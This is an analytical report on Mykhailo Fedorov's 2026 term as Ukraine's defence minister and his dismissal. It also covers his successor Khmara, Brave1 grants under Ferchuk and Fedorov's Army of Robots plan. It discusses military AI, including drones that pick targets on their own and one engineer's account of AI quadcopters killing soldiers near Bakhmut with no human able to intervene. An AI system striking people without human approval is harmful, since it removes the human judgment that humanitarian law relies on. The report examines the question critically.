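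Britain signed an agreement on 24 August to become the first foreign partner, according to the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning technology*. One of the first joint projects uses Ukrainian data to turn buried fibre-optic cables into sensors that protect British military bases, including from protesters.

Developers questioned how useful the data would be on its own. In Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, an AI specialist with the call sign Walrus, who builds drones for Ukraine's National Guard, said the hard part was having enough clean, properly labelled footage. He said label quality mattered more than model quality. Brian Streem, whose company Vermeer makes drones that navigate by matching images of terrain, argued that engineers need a defined problem before any data is useful. A model that spots a distant Shahed won't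 necessarily track a small quadcopter at 200 metres. Analysts told the outlet that Ukraine was still ahead of Russia, which had nothing like Delta for ordinary troops.

On 17 March Fedorov launched the A1 Defense AI Center. *Defence Ministry launches A1 Defense AI Center to accelerate AI use* (Levytska, 2026) describes it as the first of several technology centres inside the ministry. The centre, supported by the British government, was to analyse combat data, forecast Russian actions and develop autonomous systems and command tools. It first hired staff, processed data and set up computing infrastructure, according to the Defence Ministry's *Defense AI Center "A1"*. The Defence Ministry did not name any weapon or tool that A1 had put into service. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine said its own AI plan included a "Defence AI Factory" to support companies, which was not due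 until December 2026.

Fedorov met Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, in May. He said afterwards that work with the company had produced a system for analysing Russian air strikes and that Ukraine used Palantir's technology to plan long-range strikes. The ministry's *AI and Ukraine’s defence strategy* describes any further joint development only as a possibility.

### What software does and what people decide

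The ministry said dozens of AI systems were in use at the front by June. They guided drones to targets, navigated without GPS when Russia jammed the signal, searched footage for hidden soldiers and equipment, and controlled remote firing positions. The ministry wanted computer vision on every frontline drone but did not say how many had it or how many it had bought. An AI alternative to the Mavic was still being tested in March, according to Ukrinform's *MoD contracts record number of multicopters for front line, Fedorov says*.

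The ministry describes two common uses for models trained on Avengers data. In the first, the operator picks a target and the drone steers itself over the final stretch, so a person has already made the decision to strike. In the second, the operator sends a drone to an area, where it finds a target itself and acts "in accordance with the mission logic". The ministry does not explain when a person approves the strike in the second case, and nobody can approve it once the drone's link to the operator fails.

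That appears to conflict with the ministry's own rules. They prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target in the final stage of an interception, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Ukraine has no broader official policy on autonomous weapons, and no binding international treaty covers them.

Fedorov argued for more autonomy. In January he said that interceptors facing thousands of Shaheds had to identify and counter them independently. In March he said that the future of warfare belonged to autonomous systems, though he described their job as finding targets faster and helping to "inform decisions". He did not say in either statement which decisions must stay with a person. His case is strongest for interceptors, because Shaheds have nobody on board and may be too numerous for human pilots to handle, but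 autonomous drones that hunt infantry raise much harder questions.

AI-controlled drones may already have killed people without human intervention. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that ten AI-controlled quadcopters flew towards Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago, with no video link and no way for anyone to intervene. Operators who later flew over the area found that the drones had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. UNITED24 Media notes that his account is the only evidence of such killings.

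Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to spare anyone who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. A drone that attacks everything it sees does neither. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, called for clearer rules, since even the word "autonomous" is ambiguous.

Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who studies AI and war, doubts that human approval offers much protection, because operators are under pressure to defer to a fast and authoritative machine and gain little by overruling it, even when they are right. He also expects countries fighting for survival to use whatever they have, regardless of the law. His point about pressure is a good one, but it supports giving operators more time and clearer information rather than removing them, which would make the problem permanent.

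### The record

Fedorov's farewell post listed 22 achievements and three unfinished tasks. *Fedorov out as Ukraine's defense minister in major government shake-up* (Livingstone, 2026) names several of the achievements, including restrictions on Russia's access to Starlink, reform of the draft and soldiers' pay, and work on defence against ballistic missiles. The unfinished tasks were reorganising the ministry along NATO lines, completing the move to tenders, and building a "culture of accountability for decisions". Listing these as unfinished was frank, since reforming the ministry had been the core of his January speech to parliament.

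Fedorov also missed his best-known target of 50,000 Russian losses a month. Drone units killed or seriously wounded about 211,600 Russian soldiers in the first seven months of 2026, according to ministry figures in Levytska's *Ukrainian drones increased Russian military losses in July* (2026). The average was about 30,000 a month, 50% more than the e-Points average for 2025. But the peak, in March and April, was about 34,000 a month, far below the target and no higher than the 35,000 Fedorov had reported for December, before he took office. The counts may not cover exactly the same units or kinds of loss, but they show no sign of a breakthrough.

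Petrov reports in *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls* that, according to Fedorov, interception rates against attack drones had improved. When Fedorov met Karp in May, intercepting 95% of aerial targets was still a goal.

In September, as a former minister, Fedorov said that drones accounted for over 95% of battlefield strikes (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). An official figure from January attributed 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). Both figures could be true, because other drones also cause losses and many strikes cause none. Unlike artillery, drones film their own hits, so any count that relies on video will be biased towards them. The dominance of drones is weak evidence of what Fedorov achieved in his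 six months as minister, because Ukrainian industry could already make more than 8 million FPV drones a year by January.

Ukraine's position at the front improved during Fedorov's term. The Irish Times' *Volodymyr Zelenskiy dismisses Ukraine’s defence minister* (2026) reported a "dramatic improvement", and Livingstone found that many Ukrainians credited him with helping secure recent victories. The timing alone doesn't show how much of this was his doing, since Syrskyi and his commanders directed the fighting and Ukraine's drone industry had been growing for years.

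The Starlink restrictions may be Fedorov's strongest claim to have affected the fighting. Russian troops who lose a satellite link can immediately lose live video and contact with their commanders, whereas a procurement reform takes months to reach the front. SpaceX runs the network, so Fedorov needed the company's cooperation. The effect also depends on how quickly Russia finds a replacement. There is no reliable estimate of how much ground the restrictions saved or won back.

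The larger drone contracts probably helped too, since goods in stock reached units in nine days on average. The ministry also credited the higher reward for hitting infantry with raising Russian losses, but Fedorov had introduced the increase in autumn 2025, while he was still at Mintsyfra. Baseline supply and Avengers Labs can't explain the spring gains, because the first guaranteed drones were due in July and companies could not use the Avengers data until August.

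## The dismissal and what followed, July to December 2026

Fedorov lost his post during a change of government. Prime Minister Yulia Svyrydenko resigned, and parliament dismissed her cabinet on 14 July, according to NV's *Defense ministry operations remain steady as Fedorov’s team stays on* (2026). Outgoing ministers in Ukraine keep working until a new cabinet takes over, so Fedorov could still have returned to his job. On 15 July, Zelensky dismissed him after meeting the military leadership, RFE/RL's *Ukrainian Defense Minister Fedorov Sacked As Zelenskyy Continue Cabinet Shuffle* reported.

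Parliament approved a new government on 16 July under Serhii Koretskyi, a former head of the state energy company Naftogaz. It had 16 ministers, according to Ukrainianwall, with the defence and foreign posts still empty. The prime minister nominates most of the cabinet, but under the constitution the president nominates those two ministers. Zelensky therefore needed no separate vote to remove Fedorov and only had to nominate someone else. By 17 July he had proposed Yevhen Khmara, then acting head of the SBU. Parliament was in recess until 18 August, so Khmara served as acting minister for about a month.

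Protests began in Kyiv and other cities on the day parliament approved the new government. Khotyn and Eckel, in *'What A Nightmare'*, describe public fury at losing a minister whom many Ukrainians associated with a break from old-school military thinking and shady business interests. Demonstrators wanted Fedorov reinstated and Syrskyi removed. Farrell (2026), in *Ex-defense minister Fedorov announces new 'Army of Robots' initiative*, reports that thousands of people protested across the country for weeks.

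They got one of their two demands. Zelensky replaced Syrskyi as commander-in-chief with Mykhailo Drapatyi, the general who had overseen the launch of the Drone Line. Zelensky also met Fedorov several times and offered him other jobs, including deputy prime minister for military innovation. Fedorov publicly refused and said he would accept only the Defence Ministry.

On 18 August Fedorov released a video calling for wartime elections, which Ukraine bans under martial law. He argued that Russia has no right to decide when Ukrainians choose their government. NV noted that he didn't specify whether he meant presidential or parliamentary elections. Only a presidential election would put Zelensky's post to a vote. Fedorov's argument also leaves open how soldiers in trenches and millions of refugees abroad would take part.

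Parliament appointed Khmara the next day with 312 votes, 35 more than Fedorov had received in January.

### Why Zelensky removed him

Zelensky and Fedorov both attributed the dismissal to a conflict between the Defence Ministry and the military command, but they disagreed about who had caused it. Zelensky said coordination between the two had failed, while Fedorov said Syrskyi had blocked his reforms.

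Accounts of what the conflict was about come mainly from unnamed sources. *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine's Defense Minister* (Osmanqizi, 2026) relays reporting by Ukrainska Pravda that Zelensky could no longer tolerate the dispute between Fedorov and Syrskyi over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities. The account is plausible, but readers can't tell which side the sources were on.

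The way Ukraine divides the two jobs made such a dispute likely. The minister buys the weapons, while the General Staff, which answers to the commander-in-chief, decides what the troops need. Neither man could give the other orders. Zelensky had chosen both of them and only he could settle an argument between them, so he was partly responsible for the failure to coordinate.

Fedorov's best evidence is the slow progress of his tenders. In most purchases the General Staff names a particular drone from a particular manufacturer, and the Defence Procurement Agency signs the contract. Miroshnychenko (2026), editor of the defence-industry outlet Oboronka, writes in the opinion article *Shells, stalled contracts, and no armor for wounded* that this is quick but invites corruption and shuts out competitors. Fedorov wanted tenders based on the military's technical specifications instead, and the ministry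 was expected to start them on a large scale in the summer. By mid-August the agency had received only a very small share of the specifications.

The delay doesn't prove that Syrskyi was obstructing the reform. Writing specifications for a whole arsenal takes time and qualified people. Babel, in an article that Miroshnychenko cites, faulted Fedorov for failing to account for limited resources and resistance from the General Staff. Because the reform needed the General Staff's work, Fedorov needed either Syrskyi's consent or a president who would order Syrskyi to cooperate, and he seems to have had neither.

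Arms makers also complained about his methods. Ihor Fedirko, head of a weapons manufacturers' association, told РБК-Україна that the ministry had tried to deal with the whole market by itself and had undervalued the industry associations. Serhii Honcharov of NAUDI, another industry association, said companies never understood why Fedorov's team had removed Hanna Hvozdiar, the deputy minister responsible for the arms industry, without appointing a replacement. That left them unsure whom to talk to. Both men represent organisations that lost influence under Fedorov, so they had reason to dislike his approach. Honcharov's point about the missing replacement is still fair, because a minister who wants to change how the state buys weapons needs someone to explain the changes to the sellers.

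During the summer, the associations warned publicly that weapons supplies could break down by the end of 2026. Miroshnychenko found the danger smaller than they had feared, since the ministry kept signing contracts under the old procedure. Some funding was still held up because part of the money came from a European loan whose lenders required transparent purchasing. He attributes Fedorov's unfinished reforms to Fedorov's own mistakes, resistance from the system and lack of time, which is more convincing than either side's official version.

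If Syrskyi had been the only obstacle, Fedorov could have returned as minister after Syrskyi left. Zelensky instead offered Fedorov a post in military innovation, which suggests that he valued Fedorov's work on technology but no longer wanted him to run the ministry. Zelensky may also have been unwilling to reverse a decision under pressure from protesters.

### Khmara at the Defence Ministry

Khmara is a major general who made his career in special operations. He joined the SBU's Alpha unit in 2011, fought in the liberation of the Kyiv region and on the Donetsk front, and took part in the operation to retake Snake Island in the Black Sea, according to UNITED24 Media's *Who Is Yevhen Khmara, Ukraine’s New Defense Minister*. The outlet says he took command of Alpha in 2023, but РБК-Україна says August 2025.

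He knew e-Points as a user, since Alpha was the scheme's top scorer in May 2026. He was much less prepared for procurement, and some arms makers worried that he would struggle to continue such a large reform. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Kandidat za ukrajinskog šefa obrane ima borbeni ugled* said he would also need political skill to manage tense relations with the military.

As acting minister, Khmara promised to keep carrying the war onto Russian territory and to expand the use of anything that saved soldiers' lives, KP.UA reported. A week later he spoke about improving logistics and protecting supply routes from Russian drones, according to UNN. These aims resemble Fedorov's but are less specific. Fedirko said in September that the industry still didn't know which five or ten measurable goals the ministry had set for the end of the year. Fedorov had published such goals and missed the best-known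 one, so Khmara may have had good reason to be cautious, though his caution also makes his performance harder to judge.

Khmara kept most of Fedorov's staff. Sources in the president's party told РБК-Україна that he wanted to continue procurement reform and keep Vyskub and Banyk, the officials in charge of it. David Arakhamia, the party's leader in parliament, confirmed that Khmara wanted to keep people who had done well, 24 Kanal reported. There had been talk of deputies and department heads leaving with Fedorov for his new projects, but in late September Tetiana Nikolayenko of the ministry's public anti-corruption council told NV that "only the minister himself left". Artem Romaniukov, another member of the procurement team, had taken the team's approach to the Defence Procurement Agency.

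Khmara's clearest change was in relations with the arms industry. He resumed regular talks with the associations and brought Hvozdiar back as deputy minister. The companies agree with Fedorov's main idea, that tenders should be based on specifications, but they want several manufacturers to help write each specification so that nobody can tailor it to a single product. This would reduce the risk of tailoring, but established companies could use the process to keep newcomers out.

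By October the procurement agency had contracted four times as many drones in 2026 as in 2025, according to LB.ua's *Міноборони у 2026 році законтрактувало на 300 більше дронів ніж торік* (2026). Contracting had risen 5.5-fold in recent months. Horban (2026), in *У 2026 році Міноборони законтрактувало на 300% більше дронів, ніж торік*, adds that deliveries of FPV drones had grown almost 3.7-fold. Fedorov was minister for about two-thirds of that period, so he and Khmara share the credit. But the value of drone contracts had only doubled in the first half of the year, so the agency either bought far more after July or moved towards cheaper drones. The recent jump in contracting supports the first explanation.

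Khmara has also kept and extended e-Points. On 5 December Ukrinform reported that units would earn points for hitting the Geran-4 and Geran-5, jet-powered versions of the Shahed. A confirmed hit on one of these by light air defences earns five times as many points as a hit on a propeller-driven Shahed. The ministry said that at first only aircraft could shoot down the jet-powered drones effectively, but that units now had fast interceptor drones and autonomous gun turrets that could do so.

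Fedorov had left office claiming that Ukraine intercepted 91% of drones, a figure in the headline of Osmanqizi's *From Starlink to a 91% Drone Interception Rate* (2026). Fast jet-powered drones can undo such gains if crews are trained and equipped for slower targets. According to LB.ua, Khmara said in October that one crew had shot down five jet-powered Shaheds with five Bars interceptors, and that the ministry was studying and spreading its methods. One crew's results are not enough to establish the interceptor's hit rate. The new points may help because units must document their hits to earn them, but units earn no points for recording misses.

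Khmara said in October that hunting Russian drone pilots and their ground equipment should be a separate specialisation, with units behind the front line that treat it as their main task, according to Ukrinform. Fedorov's e-Points scheme had raised the points for killing a pilot to direct units towards the same targets. Khmara's approach better addresses the old complaint that e-Points, rather than commanders, set priorities, because a specialised unit would hunt pilots on orders, regardless of the points on offer.

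The new work on autonomy has been modest. In November the ministry and Brave1 were expanding the use of "multi drone control", described in Ukrinform's *Міноборони та Brave1 масштабують технологію групового керування дронами, стійку до РЕБ*. Drones take off one after another and fly to a set point without GPS, so Russian jamming of satellite signals doesn't stop them. Units were already using the system to deliver supplies at the front. Supply runs are a sensible place to start because the software doesn't have to decide whom to kill, but the system is still far from a swarm that divides up targets and attacks them.

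The sharing of Avengers data also went ahead as planned under Fedorov, and there is no public sign that Khmara has dropped any of the main drone or AI programmes he inherited.

The harder problems he inherited have little to do with AI. Miroshnychenko lists several:

- **Shells.** In some areas Russian drones make the first 20 kilometres behind the front deadly, while a standard 155 mm shell reaches only 14. The longer-range shells that Fedorov wanted are scarce, because buyers around the world have reserved the propellant for years ahead.
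- **Contracts.** Makers of complex weapons need orders lasting at least 12 to 18 months. The ministry had announced long-term contracts, but in practice companies still bought components with their own profits and hoped for an order.
- **Evacuation.** The state ordered tens of thousands of ground robots but hardly any new armoured vehicles. A robot can pull a wounded soldier across the most dangerous stretch, but someone then has to drive the soldier to safety.
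- **Exports.** Arms factories were running at barely half their capacity and wanted to sell abroad. Zelensky had backed exports a year earlier, but the rules had changed at least twice without working properly.

The export problem supports Oleksandr Hara's January warning that much of what held the industry back was outside the defence minister's powers. The defence ministry, the economy ministry, the National Security and Defence Council and presidential advisers all had a say, and nobody was clearly responsible, so a change of defence minister could not fix the problem.

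### Ferchuk at the digital ministry

Oksana Ferchuk, who has run Mintsyfra since 16 July, had worked at the Defence Ministry since 2022, most recently as deputy minister for digital transformation. In an August interview with Ekonomichna Pravda, she said she had not planned to leave and that the offer had come from several people at once. She repeatedly refused to name them or to say whether any belonged to the president's team.

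Her appointment annoyed parliament's digital committee. On 6 August, three weeks after parliament had voted, the committee decided to ask Koretskyi why it had not been able to consider her candidacy beforehand, ForUA reported, citing parliament's press service. The members also invited her to present her programme. Their complaint concerned procedure, not her ability. Fedorov also said that nobody had discussed the choice with him. Mintsyfra had been largely his team's project under him and then Borniakov, and her appointment ended that.

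On the day she took over, Fedorov said it was important to watch what happened to Mintsyfra and Brave1, according to LB.ua. He had told the digital committee in January that Brave1's grants might not survive his departure from the ministry.

They have survived. In a column for РБК-Україна on her first 100 days, published in November, Ferchuk reported 116 new Brave1 grants worth more than UAH 963 million (about $21 million), including grants for radars and air-to-air missiles. The average grant was about UAH 8.3 million, more than twice the average up to January. Brave1 was spending over three times as much per month as it had averaged since 2023, though some of that increase may have begun before Ferchuk arrived. Larger grants make sense for missiles and radars, which cost far more to develop than a small drone, but they also mean that each failure wastes more money.

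Brave1 has also opened an investment portal to connect Ukrainian engineers with vetted foreign investors. It launched a first joint competition with NATO, worth €10 million, for counter-drone projects. The Diia.City tax regime gained 421 members in the same 100 days, including 78 defence-technology developers and 17 AI companies. The ministry also began a trial of drones carrying blood and donor organs.

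Ferchuk told Ekonomichna Pravda in August that she was keeping her predecessor's deputies and strategy. Her AI plans continue Borniakov's work on a national language model and an "agentic state". She presents "sovereign AI", which Ukraine would build and control itself, as the basis for that state, and argues that it would take account of the Ukrainian context. There is also a practical argument for it, since a government that uses a foreign model for public services depends on the foreign company's prices, rules and continued goodwill.

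She wrote in her column that the ministry's existing AI assistant, Diia.AI, had helped 3.7 million people in three months. That is evidence of demand for AI services, but not that a national model would answer people better than a foreign one.

### Fedorov outside government

Fedorov turned to private defence technology soon after parliament confirmed his successor. At the end of August he travelled to the United States to meet supporters, donors and technology leaders. He also announced a fund to help Ukrainian companies develop weapons and produce them on a larger scale. Days later he said he would start his own defence-technology company, Farrell reports. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, was to be one of its first investors.

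Karp's involvement creates a possible conflict of interest. Fedorov dealt with Palantir as minister, and Ukraine uses its software, though this isn't evidence that he favoured the company. Many of his former staff still run procurement at the ministry, which could become a customer of his company as well as of Palantir. Open tenders, the reform he left unfinished, would protect best against suspicion.

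On 26 September, at the IT Arena conference in Lviv, Fedorov announced Army of Robots. He modelled it on the Army of Drones and called it an "ecosystem" that would invest in companies, run its own projects, test machines with the military and expand production of those that worked. He did not name the organisation behind it, and his press team did not answer when the Kyiv Independent asked.

Fedorov set two deadlines. Within six months, by about the end of March 2027, a humanoid robot is to kill a Russian soldier for the first time. Within twelve months, robots are to carry out the first successful assault on an enemy position without infantry.

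He wants the first machines to be cheap, roughly human-shaped robots that take over the infantry's deadliest jobs: carrying ammunition, pulling out the wounded, clearing mines and holding positions. *Ukraine's former defense minister, dismissed suddenly, has announced Army of Robots* (Mukhina, 2026) gives a target price of $10,000 to $20,000 each and a need for tens of thousands. Ukraine could probably afford them if they worked, since even 50,000 at the higher price would cost $1 billion, compared with the $7.4 billion in drone contracts that the procurement agency signed in the first half of 2026.

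Today's ground robots do much less. They mostly carry supplies and evacuate the wounded, because Russian FPV drones have made driving near the front extremely dangerous. People steer almost all of them, usually over Starlink. Some of the best units have used armed robots to fire on Russian positions or assault them, but people still have to recharge, reload and repair the robots in the field. Even after the best-known robot assaults, the army did not count the ground as taken until soldiers were there.

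The six-month goal is easier to meet, but meeting it would prove less, because one remotely controlled humanoid could kill one soldier on camera and still be of no use to an ordinary brigade. Wheels and tracks are simpler and cheaper than legs, though a human-shaped machine might cope better with trenches and dugouts.

The twelve-month goal would matter more, but it depends on what Fedorov means by "without infantry". In the AI-generated launch video, people control the robots remotely and enter a position once the robots have cleared it. Ukrainian units have already come close to that. Holding a trench for days with no soldiers nearby would be much harder, because the robots would need fresh batteries, ammunition and repairs under constant drone attack.
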